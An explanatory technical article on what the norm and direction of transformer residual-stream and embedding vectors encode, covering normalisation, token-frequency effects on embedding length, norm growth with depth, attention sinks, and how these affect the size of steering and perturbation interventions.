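# What the length and the direction of a transformer's internal vectors encode, and what this means for safety interventions

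## How a transformer stores tokens as vectors and what normalisation does to their length

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token internally as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Like an arrow, a vector has a length (its norm) and a direction. Several techniques for making models safer alter these vectors, either while the model runs or during its training. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models mostly treat direction as the carrier of meaning. They agree much less about what the norm contributes, which depends heavily on normalisation, an operation that resets a vector to a standard size before the next part of the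 network uses it.

### From token to logits

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the architecture in terms that much later work has taken over. The model begins by looking up a fixed vector for each token in a table. This is the token embedding, and it forms the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. A stack of blocks then updates the stream. Each block contains an attention sublayer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer. A sublayer reads the stream by applying a linear map to it, computes something from the result, and writes by adding its output back. If e is the embedding and f₁, f₂, … are the successive writes, the stream after n sublayers is

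h = e + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

Each sublayer adds its output to the stream, and that output stays there unless a later sublayer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads cancel earlier outputs this way.

Attention moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. A softmax function turns the scores for each query into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights set how much of each value flows into the query's position. The MLP works on each position separately. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a bias, sets negative entries to zero, and then applies a second matrix and bias.

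After the last block, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row of the matrix. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A transformer with no blocks would pass the embedding straight to the unembedding, so it could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The model's other abilities come from what the sublayers add to the vector.

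### Norm, direction and the linear representation hypothesis

The norm of a vector h with d entries is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖h‖. Dividing h by its norm gives a vector ĥ of length one, which is the direction. So

h = ‖h‖ · ĥ

The vector (3, 4), for example, has norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the norm by the direction gives back the original vector. This split works for every vector except zero, which has no direction. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) bases its experiments on it. The direction has much more capacity than the norm. In Pythia-410M, the small open model the paper mainly studies, a vector has 1,024 entries, so its direction has 1,023 degrees of freedom and its norm is a single number.

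The best-known idea about what these vectors encode is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents concepts as directions in the space of its internal vectors. It has roots in older work on word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equalled the step from "man" to "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, that networks represent some of them that way.

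Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, put the hypothesis as a formula. A stream vector is a sum of a few concept vectors c, each with a positive coefficient a:

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₖcₖ

The concept vectors have length one and are nearly perpendicular. k is small compared with the number of concepts available to the model. The vector for "Paris" might combine "France", "capital cities" and "art", but not "baseball".

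This formula involves lengths, but not the norm of h. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposed that "linear" should mean two things: features combine by addition, and a feature becomes more intense by scaling along its direction. A concept's intensity is therefore its own coefficient, whereas the norm of h combines all the coefficients. If the concept vectors are perpendicular, ‖h‖² equals a₁² + a₂² + … + aₖ², so a long vector might hold one intense concept or many faint ones. Vardhan and Teja observe that the hypothesis in its usual form doesn't cover magnitude. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that it is a family of claims, none of which fixes a scale. On their account, lengths enter only through the measurements that researchers choose as evidence.

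The strong form of the hypothesis has counterexamples, one of which directly concerns norm. Lee and colleagues cite work on the GRU, an older recurrent type of network, which found that it stores a token's position in concentric layers, so the distance from the centre carries information. Other work they cite found that transformers place the days of the week on a circle, which requires a plane rather than a single direction. The GRU result doesn't necessarily apply to transformers, which normalise their vectors at every sublayer, but it does show that the hypothesis alone can't settle the role of norm.

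### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two normalisation operations are in common use. LayerNorm takes a vector x and computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the mean of the entries of x, and σ is their standard deviation, √((1/d) Σ(xᵢ − μ)² + ε). The gain γ and the bias β are vectors that the model learns in training, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The term ε is a very small constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a simpler operation without the mean and the bias:

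RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((1/d) Σxᵢ² + ε)

Both operations discard the scale of their input. If we ignore ε and multiply x by a positive number a, the mean becomes aμ and the standard deviation becomes aσ. LayerNorm then computes (ax − aμ)/(aσ), in which a cancels. For RMSNorm, Zhang and Sennrich show that RMS(ax) = a·RMS(x), so a cancels again.

For example, let x = (1, 1, 7, 7), with every gain equal to one and every bias zero. The root mean square of x is 5, so RMSNorm returns (0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4). Its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 3, so LayerNorm returns (−1, −1, 1, 1). Doubling the input to (2, 2, 14, 14) doubles the root mean square to 10, the mean to 8 and the standard deviation to 6, so both outputs stay the same. With ε included, the outputs change very slightly, but the difference matters only for vectors whose entries are tiny.

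Since RMS(x) is ‖x‖ divided by √d, RMSNorm in effect replaces a vector by its direction times √d and then multiplies each coordinate by its gain. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that the possible outputs form an ellipsoid around the origin. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean, which removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1). Its output therefore depends only on the direction of the mean-subtracted vector. For example, adding 3 to every entry of x changes the norm and direction of x but not the output of LayerNorm.

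RMSNorm gives some reason to think that the Euclidean norm is a natural quantity here rather than an artefact of the coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that RMSNorm with one shared gain is the same operation in any rotated coordinate system, and rotation preserves norms and angles. When they rotated an entire 200-million-parameter model in this way, its loss barely changed. Mackey and colleagues add that RMSNorm and the additive stream together single out the zero vector, the point from which the norm measures distance.

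Normalisation also keeps only the proportions between concepts' coefficients, so strengthening one concept weakens the others in the normalised vector that a sublayer reads. Suppose a vector contains "France" with coefficient 3 and "capital cities" with coefficient 4, on perpendicular directions. Its norm is 5, so its normalised components are 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling the whole vector leaves these components unchanged, but doubling only the "France" coefficient changes them to 0.83 and 0.55, so "capital cities" shrinks even though its coefficient is still 4.

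GPT-2 can work without the division by the standard deviation after retraining. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that this division, unlike the mean, gain and bias, can't be absorbed into the neighbouring weights. They replaced it with a fixed constant in every GPT-2 model, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The final loss on a filtered validation set was only about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model. Removing all the steps at once ruined the models. To keep the procedure stable, they also added a training penalty that pushed the standard deviations at different token positions towards a common value. Part of the retraining therefore made the vectors more alike in size, as the division had done.

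### Why norm sets the weight of later writes

The position of the normalisation step decides what happens to the stream itself. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the two main designs, where N stands for either kind of normalisation and F for a sublayer:

post-norm: new h = N(h + F(h))

pre-norm: new h = h + F(N(h))

The original transformer was post-norm, so it normalised the stream back to a standard size after every write. Pre-norm has since become the standard because post-norm models are harder to train. Xiong and colleagues proved that, in a simplified post-norm model at the start of training, the expected gradients near the output are large, which makes high learning rates unstable. On a German-to-English translation task, their post-norm model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, without the usual slow warm-up of the learning rate, and about 34 with it. Pre-norm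 models did not need the warm-up. They have one more normalisation, just before the unembedding.

In a pre-norm model each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream, and the stream itself keeps whatever length it has. Take a stream vector h at some position, and let f be what the next sublayer writes there. Now replace h by a·h, with a positive. The normalised copy is the same as before. Attention at other positions also reads a normalised copy, so nothing changes there either. The sublayer therefore writes the same f, and the new state is

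a·h + f = a·(h + f/a)

Multiplying the stream h by a positive number a and then adding a write f gives ah + f, which points the same way as h + f/a. The stream's new direction is the same as if the write had been divided by a instead. The norm of the stream therefore determines how far later writes can turn it.

Suppose that, in a plane inside the residual stream, h = (10, 0) and a write adds f = (0, 2) at right angles to it. The write turns the vector by an angle whose tangent is the length of f divided by the length of h, which is 2/10 = 0.2.

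| Stream before the write | Stream after the write | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (10, 2) | 11.3° |
| (20, 0), h doubled | (20, 2) | 5.7° |
| (5, 0), h halved | (5, 2) | 21.8° |

Figliolia and Millidge (2026) make the same argument in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* and raise a practical problem that follows from it. A sublayer has no access to the norm of the vector it is about to modify, so it can match the size of its write to the stream only on average over tokens. The write is too small for a token with an unusually long vector and too large for one with an unusually short vector. This problem is more serious because norms tend to grow with depth.

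Their first remedy was to multiply each write by the current norm, which makes the resulting direction independent of that norm. Training became highly unstable, because writes often point partly along the stream and the resulting gains multiplied from layer to layer. A version that removes the parallel part of each write, controls the size of the rest and tracks the norm separately did train, and it outperformed ordinary transformers, by a wider margin in deeper models. This suggests that the dependence on norm matters in practice, but it doesn't prove that the mechanism limits existing models, because the redesign changed several things at once.

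Real writes are rarely at exact right angles to the stream. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (He, Zhang and Yan, 2026) splits each write into a part parallel to the current vector and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part changes the vector's norm, while the perpendicular part turns the vector and also adds some length. If the write in the example were (2, 2), the stream would go from (10, 0) to (12, 2) and turn by 9.5 degrees instead of 11.3, because the parallel part lengthens the vector that the perpendicular part turns. A wholly parallel write that doesn't reverse the vector leaves its direction unchanged, but makes it harder or easier for every later write to turn.

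The derivation is exact for only one write. The rescaling changes the vector's direction after that write, so the next sublayer reads a different input and may write something different, and the effects can spread through the rest of the network. Rescaling after the last write has no effect, because the final normalisation removes it before the model computes its logits. Multiplying the embedding and every write by the same factor also leaves the output unchanged. The effect of a rescaling therefore depends on the vector's size relative to the writes still to come. Some models normalise each sublayer's output as well as its input, a design that Figliolia and Millidge discuss as sandwich norm. The argument also applies to these models, because it requires only that the input is normalised.

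*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a study of extreme values in the stream, describes norm as having little effect in the forward pass but mattering in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights during training. If N(a·h) equals N(h) for every a, then a change of fixed size to a long vector alters the normalised copy less than the same change to a short one, so the gradient through the normalisation step is smaller for longer vectors.

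### Reading information out and changing the vector

To find out what norm and direction do in a trained model, researchers can either try to read information out of the vectors or change the vectors and see what stops working.

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict some property of the text from the model's stored vectors. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the vectors contain that information in a form that a simple function can extract. Failure is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues describe the case of a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, which looked like evidence that the model did not encode the board linearly. Probes trained to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from the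 opponent's reached 99 per cent, which showed that the model did encode the board linearly, but by whose turn it was rather than by colour.

Vardhan and Teja trained probes to predict a token's part of speech from its vector in Pythia models, which use LayerNorm. The probes were right 82.3 per cent of the time when given the full vector, 81.6 per cent when given only its direction, and 29.7 per cent when given only its norm. Guessing would be right 16.7 per cent of the time. The norm's low score is partly to be expected, since it is one number and the direction is described by a thousand. But the full vector scored barely higher than direction alone, which shows that the norm adds almost no information about part of speech.

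A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so researchers test for use by intervening while the model runs. A magnitude perturbation multiplies h by a number and keeps its direction, while an angular perturbation turns h and keeps its norm. When Vardhan and Teja applied both to Pythia at equal displacement, rescaling harmed the model's judgements of subject–verb agreement more than turning did, even though norm had done poorly in the part-of-speech probe. They conclude that what a vector encodes is not always a guide to how the model computes with it. The derivation above suggests one possible reason, since changing a norm partway through the network alters the weight of all later writes.

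He and colleagues intervened on the writes instead of the stream. In every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, they scaled the parallel or the perpendicular part of each write up or down and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss (lower is better). Removing the perpendicular part of the attention writes raised perplexity by tens of thousands of points, and removing it from the MLP writes raised perplexity by millions. The model tolerated a much wider range of changes to the parallel part, but scaling that part of the MLP writes below zero or above its normal size quickly damaged the model. Their wider tests covered the Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families, so the greater sensitivity to direction isn't specific to one architecture.

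Safety methods that add to or perturb these vectors must choose the size of the change as well as its direction. A change of the same length turns a short vector much further than a long one, and knowing a concept's direction doesn't determine how large the change should be. Yao and colleagues give the example of a study that used a refusal vector in two ways. The study added the vector to the stream at its original length, so its length affected the result. It also scaled the vector to unit length before projecting it out of the stream, where only the direction mattered.

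## The length of a token's input embedding: frequency and informativeness

The residual stream starts as the token embedding, so the embedding's norm helps determine how much the first layers' outputs can change the stream's direction. This norm varies with how often the token occurs and how much it reveals about the surrounding text. The most developed theory of how the norm relates to informativeness comes from work on word vectors that predate transformers.

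### Information gain in skip-gram vectors

Skip-gram with negative sampling, the method behind the word2vec vectors, trains a model to tell a word's real neighbours in a text from randomly drawn words. Each word w gets a vector u_w for its role as the centre word and a second vector v_w for its role as a neighbour. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, showed that the squared norm of u_w tracks the word's information gain, which is how much seeing the word changes what to expect nearby. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

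KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) · log( p(w′|w) / p(w′) )

Here p(w′|w) is the probability of finding w′ near w, p(w′) is the share of w′ in the text, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. In a language with only two equally common words, a word whose neighbours split evenly between them would have a KL of 0. A word whose neighbours split 90–10 would have a KL of 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37. In text8, an English corpus of 17 million words, "the" has a KL of 0.04, because almost anything can appear near it. "Dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, has a KL of 10.31.

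The derivation assumes a perfectly trained model. For each real neighbour, the method draws ν random words from a distribution q. The model computes the probability that w′ is a real neighbour from the dot product of the two vectors, and at the optimum this equals the true probability:

p(w′|w) / (p(w′|w) + ν·q(w′)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u_w · v_w′))

Solving for p(w′|w) gives

p(w′|w) = ν · q(w′) · exp(u_w · v_w′)

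This is a member of an exponential family, a set of distributions with the form

p(w′|u) = q(w′) · exp(u · v_w′ − ψ(u))

where ψ(u) makes the probabilities sum to one. Every vector u picks out one distribution over neighbours. For two vectors that lie close together, a second-order expansion of ψ gives the KL divergence between their distributions:

2 · KL ≈ (u₁ − u₂)ᵀ G (u₁ − u₂)

G is the covariance matrix of the neighbour vectors, so KL behaves like a squared distance. Oyama and colleagues next assume that some vector u₀ reproduces the overall word distribution. With u₁ = u_w and u₂ = u₀, the left side becomes 2 · KL(w). Training doesn't supply u₀, so they approximate it by ū, the average word vector weighted by frequency:

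2 · KL(w) ≈ ‖G^½ (u_w − ū)‖²

A word's information gain (KL) is therefore about half the squared length of its vector, once the vector has been centred and linearly transformed. The theory doesn't strictly cover the raw norm, but the raw squared norm also rose almost linearly with KL, with an R² of 0.83 among the 1,820 words that occurred more than 1,000 times. R² was only about 0.4 for −log p(w), which depends on frequency alone.

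### Removing the effect of frequency

Rare words tend to be informative, but their KL values are also inflated by chance. With a window of ten words on each side, a word that occurs once has at most twenty neighbours, too few to resemble a distribution over a vocabulary of 254,000. Oyama and colleagues estimated this error by shuffling the corpus, which keeps every word's count but removes any relation between a word and its neighbours, so any remaining KL is sampling error. They averaged this error over ten shuffles and subtracted it from the original KL. For the norms, they sorted words into narrow frequency bins and subtracted the third percentile of the squared norm in each bin, because retraining the vectors on shuffled text would have taken too much computation.

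The correction made the norm a better measure of informativeness. Proper nouns appear in more specific contexts than verbs do, so they should have longer vectors. With the correction, the chance that a random proper noun had a larger squared norm than a random verb rose from 66 to 84 per cent. A second test used pairs such as "cat" and "munchkin", a breed of cat, and took the word with the shorter vector as the broader term. The correction raised accuracy from 25 to 62 per cent on pairs where the broader term was the rarer word, but lowered it from 94 to 76 per cent where the broader term was the more frequent word. Much of the raw norm's success on the latter pairs had therefore come from frequency, but the corrected norm still did better than chance on both kinds of pair.

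The result also depends on long training. On a Wikipedia corpus of 2.4 billion words, it held after 100 passes through the text but not after 10. In the shorter run, words that occurred fewer than 100 times had short vectors instead of long ones.

### Why the training objective changes the sign

Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, compared skip-gram training with the softmax loss that language models use. Both fit a model of the form

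p(w|c) = π(w) · exp(w · c) / Z(c)

In the dot product, w is the vector of the word to be predicted and c is the vector of its context. Z(c) makes the probabilities sum to one. The objectives differ in π(w), a word's weight before the dot product adjusts it.

In skip-gram training π(w) is the word's own frequency. The random words that the model learns to reject come mostly from the frequent end of the vocabulary, which offsets the many times frequent words appear as real neighbours. At the optimum,

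w · c = log( p(w,c) / (p(w)·p(c)) ) − log ν

If a word appears near c exactly as often as chance predicts, its dot product with c is −log ν, however common the word is. The dot product differs from this value only when the word appears near c more or less often than chance predicts, and informative words deviate from chance the most.

With a softmax loss, π(w) is the same for every word, so the dot product has to reflect word frequency as well. "The" makes up about 5.9 per cent of English text and "isotropy" about 3.5 words in 100 million. In a context that favours neither, a softmax model must give "the" a logit about 14.3 higher than that of "isotropy" to match their frequencies. One way to do this is to give "the" a longer vector. Under idealised assumptions, including context vectors of length one, the squared norm is roughly 2d · log p(w) plus a constant, so frequent and uninformative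 words get the longest vectors. Yokoi and colleagues report that causal language models, which predict each token from the ones before it, also show this tendency.

The link between a token's frequency and the length of its vector is only a tendency, because the loss constrains dot products, not norms. A model can also lower a rare token's logit by giving it a long vector that points away from the usual context. GPT-2 seems to do this. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that many of GPT-2's longest unembedding vectors belong to rare tokens. The longer vectors also tended to have more negative dot products with the bias of the final LayerNorm, which lowers their logits in every context.

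### Input and output embeddings

The softmax argument applies to the vector of the predicted word, which in a transformer is a row of the unembedding matrix. It also applies to the input embedding only if the model is tied, meaning that it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. GPT-2, Gemma and the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters are tied, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and the larger Qwen3 models use separate matrices.

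*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model. After 20 billion training tokens, the untied input embeddings had barely moved from their starting values, and most had norms between 0.8 and 1.0. The untied output vectors and the tied vectors had changed much more, and in both, norms rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. In a tied model, about 70 per cent of the gradient signal reaching the shared matrix in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side, so the input norm in tied models is largely a by-product of learning to predict the next token.

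An untied input embedding isn't subject to that pressure. The loss changes a token's row only when the token occurs in the training text, so a rare token stays near its starting value. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that a token seen once accumulates at most about a hundred-thousandth of the gradient signal of a token seen a million times. More training alone can therefore give frequent tokens longer input embeddings.

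Published papers disagree about whether frequent tokens have longer or shorter embeddings, partly because they study different vectors. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) treats it as established that frequent tokens have smaller norms, but one of the two studies it cites, by Oyama and colleagues, is mainly about skip-gram. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) does report a correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of its embedding's entries. Multiplying that variance by the number of entries gives the embedding's squared norm after the mean of its entries is subtracted, so by this measure rarer tokens tended to have longer vectors in that study.

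### Norms and under-trained tokens in current open models

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, 2026) measured input norms in four recent open models. They estimated token frequencies from 540 megabytes of public text because none of the developers has published its training data. Their baseline was rows that were never trained, such as the padding that rounds a vocabulary up to a convenient size.

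| Model | Entries per vector | Median norm, ordinary tokens | Median norm, untrained rows | Norm as frequency rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5,120 | 0.93 | 0.228 | rises from 0.78 to 1.11, then falls to 1.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 0.89 | 0.199 | rises to 0.96, then falls to 0.79 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2,048 | 0.81 | 0 | rises to 0.86, then falls |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 6,144 | 1.60 | 0.019 | rises from 1.57 to 1.75 |

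MiniMax's median embedding length is nearly twice that of MiniCPM5, so it would be unsafe to assume a value for Llama or Gemma models, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure. The number of entries per embedding explains only part of the variation between models. Dividing each median by the square root of that number gives a typical entry size of about 0.013 in Qwen3.8-27B and 0.020 in MiniMax.

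In Qwen3.8-27B, input norm had a rank correlation of 0.68 with token frequency, while output norm had almost none (0.03). The softmax argument would suggest the reverse. The result fits the simpler explanation that frequent tokens have longer input embeddings because they have moved further from their starting values. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall in norm among the most frequent tokens to a pull towards the average direction. The frequency at which norms start to fall differs even between the two Qwen models, which share a vocabulary, so norm gives only a rough estimate of frequency and needs separate calibration for each model.

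Norms are much better for identifying tokens that received no training. The vocabularies of all four models contain a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, but 13 of those bytes can't occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding. Among the 128 non-ASCII byte tokens, only those 13 had norms far below the range of trained tokens, and this was true in every model. Tokens for valid bytes too rare to appear in the sample had norms close to those of ordinary tokens.

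Under-trained tokens can make a model behave erratically. The best known are the "glitch tokens" that Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described in 2023, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo used embedding norms to search for such tokens automatically. The input norm indicates under-training only in untied models, and it depends on how the developer initialised the embeddings and on weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at each training step. For tied models, Land and Bartolo used the output vectors instead and had to pick some known under-trained tokens by hand as a reference.

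### Averages over many contexts

A token has a single input embedding, but its vector in the residual stream differs from one context to the next. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, collected about 12 million such vectors from six models with fewer than 1 billion parameters each. For each token they used the identity

Q = M + V

Q is the average squared norm of the token's vectors, M is the squared norm of their average, and V is their total variance around that average, so Q = M + V. If Q is nearly the same for every token, a token with a short average vector must have widely scattered vectors.

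In the sixth layer of BERT, the vectors for "once" and "winked" had almost the same mean squared length (Q = 494 and 486). The vectors for "once" pointed in more varied directions, so they cancelled more when averaged. Their average therefore had a smaller squared length (M = 240, compared with 405 for "winked"), and their variance was larger (V = 254, compared with 81). Frequent tokens generally had shorter average vectors and higher variance.

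In the middle layers of BERT and RoBERTa, the trade-off was almost exact. In GPT-2 it was much weaker, with an R² of about 0.5. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira think this is probably because BERT and RoBERTa are post-norm, so normalisation keeps their vectors at a similar length, while GPT-2 is pre-norm. Most current language models are pre-norm, so GPT-2 is probably the better guide to them. In any of these models, a token's average vector can be short because the token is used in varied ways, even if its individual vectors are not short.

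Oyama and colleagues also tested whether the norm of a single contextual vector tracks information gain. They used final-layer vectors, where the softmax has the same exponential form as in skip-gram. The fit was weak, with an R² of 0.56 for RoBERTa, 0.11 for Llama 2 and 0.05 for GPT-2. Their transformation raised R² to 0.43 for GPT-2 but lowered it to 0.20 for RoBERTa.

### What a fixed-size change does to different tokens

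Suppose an intervention adds a vector of length 0.2 at right angles to an input embedding. In Qwen3.8-27B, this vector is 22 per cent as long as the median token's embedding and turns it by about 12 degrees. It is 88 per cent as long as an embedding still at the length of the untrained rows, and turns that embedding by 41 degrees. In MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, it turns the median token's embedding by 7 degrees. The turn varies less among well-trained tokens in the same model. In Qwen3.8-27B, it ranges from about 10 degrees at the typical length for the frequency band with the longest embeddings to about 14 degrees for the band with the shortest.

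The first sublayer of a pre-norm model reads a normalised copy of the embedding, so its response to a change depends on the size of the change relative to the embedding's length. Defences that add noise of the same size to every embedding therefore disturb short embeddings more than long ones. The same is true of training methods that let an adversary move every embedding within the same radius.

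A larger relative change doesn't always have a larger effect on the answer. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) found that perturbation made outputs fluctuate more for questions with larger input-embedding norms (correlations of 0.42 to 0.63 on three benchmarks). The correlations pool results from several models, so they may partly reflect differences between the models.

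## Vector lengths inside real models and what can be read from them

In the open models that Zhang and colleagues measured, a typical input embedding has a norm between about 0.8 and 1.6. Vectors deeper in the residual stream are usually much longer. Vardhan and Teja, for example, give a typical range of 15 to 25 for the middle layers of Pythia-410M. Norms in the stream also differ between tokens and between model families, and these differences may or may not carry information about the text.

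### Growth with depth

In many models the norm grows roughly exponentially, meaning that each layer multiplies it by about the same factor. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, measurements from 2023 found a factor of about 1.045 between layers 5 and 41, which makes the vector nearly five times as long over those 36 layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes much larger total growth, with norms often rising by several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers.

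The usual explanation starts from the fact that a sublayer reads only a normalised copy of the stream. To delete an old feature, a sublayer would have to write that feature's negative at exactly the right size, which is difficult without access to the norm. It is easier to write new features that are larger than the old ones. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) puts a number on this. If L layers have each written an independent vector of length one, the cross terms average to zero and the expected squared norm of the stream is

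1 + 1 + … + 1 = L

The stream is then about √L long, so the next layer has to write a vector of about that length to overwrite it.

Writes of constant length can't make the stream's norm grow exponentially. Over L layers, the norm grows as √L if the writes are at right angles to one another, and as L if they all point the same way. Exponential growth requires writes that lengthen in proportion to the stream. If each layer's write is at right angles to the stream and c times as long, the norm is multiplied by √(1 + c²) at each layer. For a factor of 1.045, c would have to be about 0.30. The writes in GPT-2 XL are too short to produce the observed growth at right angles to the stream, so they must point partly along it.

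Some of the growth is built into the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the matrices through which attention writes its output get larger with depth at about the same rate as the output. The MLPs in layers 30 to 43 also produce steadily larger outputs from one layer to the next when given random inputs of a fixed size. *Learning in Compact Spaces* notes that training usually penalises large weights, and suggests that the extra size probably comes from γ, the gain in each normalisation step. *LayerRoPE* found that the gains do change regularly with depth, with about 99 per cent of their entries following a shared trajectory across layers in 16 language models.

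The norm doesn't always grow steadily with depth, and in some models from EleutherAI, the group that trained Pythia, it falls for part of the network. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compared the length of the vector each layer adds to the stream with the length of the stream itself in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio drops sharply near the middle of the network, and later layers change the stream much less than earlier ones, except for the last few. Researchers call this loss of influence the "curse of depth", and one proposed remedy divides the normalised input of layer l by √l. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves that, in a pre-norm model trained with weight decay, the size of the final vectors can grow at most exponentially with the number of layers, which leaves room for slower growth.

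Adding a vector of fixed length therefore turns the stream less at later layers. In GPT-2 XL, a perpendicular vector that turns the stream by 20 degrees at layer 5 would turn it by about 4 degrees at layer 41.

### The first token and attention sinks

In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt has a much longer vector than the tokens that follow it. A few entries of the vector, called massive activations, account for most of this length. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes them as outliers that often exceed the typical scale by several orders of magnitude and appear only in intermediate layers. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Timkey and van Schijndel first identified such entries in GPT-2 in 2021.

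Massive activations begin and end abruptly. In LLaMA-2-7B, they appear after the MLP in the second block and remain in the residual stream until the last MLP. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one entry of the responsible MLP's input vector triggers them once it is large enough, or small enough in some models. A start-of-text marker in the first position gets the same vector in every prompt because it can't attend to any other token.

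Tokens with massive activations usually become attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of later tokens' attention although they carry little meaning. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant.

Normalisation connects the two phenomena. Take a vector with 4,096 entries, where one is 1,000 and the rest are 1 or −1. Its norm is about 1,002 and its root mean square is about 15.7. RMSNorm, with all gains equal to one, turns the large entry into 63.9 and the others into about ±0.06. The next sublayer therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the small entries encode. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* argues that these sparse, nearly constant inputs make attention sinks possible. Doubling the large entry to 2,000 would almost double the norm but raise the normalised entry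 only from 63.9 to 64.0, so the exact norm of such a token's vector has little effect on the sublayers that receive it.

Researchers disagree about whether sinks are a fault. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* cites some who see them as structural anchors with a function in the model. In either case, an intervention of fixed size affects the first token very differently from other tokens. If the first token's vector is 20 times as long as the others, an added vector that turns an ordinary token's vector by 20 degrees will turn the first token's by only about 1 degree.

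### How much norms vary between tokens

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured how much norms vary within a layer. They ran text from ten corpora through seven models and calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean). A coefficient of 10 per cent means that norms typically differ from the mean by about a tenth. Most of their detailed figures come from a layer three quarters of the way through each model, where they later applied steering.

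For the last token of the prompt, the coefficient was between about 4 and 15 per cent in the six Llama and Qwen models. In Gemma-2-9B it ranged from 17 per cent on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, to 88 per cent on scientific papers from arXiv. Corpora that produced high variation in one family didn't always do so in another. On CNN and Daily Mail news articles, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had its highest figure, 13 per cent, while Gemma had its second lowest, 21 per cent, so Gemma's norms seem to depend on different properties of the text than Llama's do.

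The figures change greatly with the choice of tokens. The following coefficients are averages over the ten corpora.

| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
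| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |

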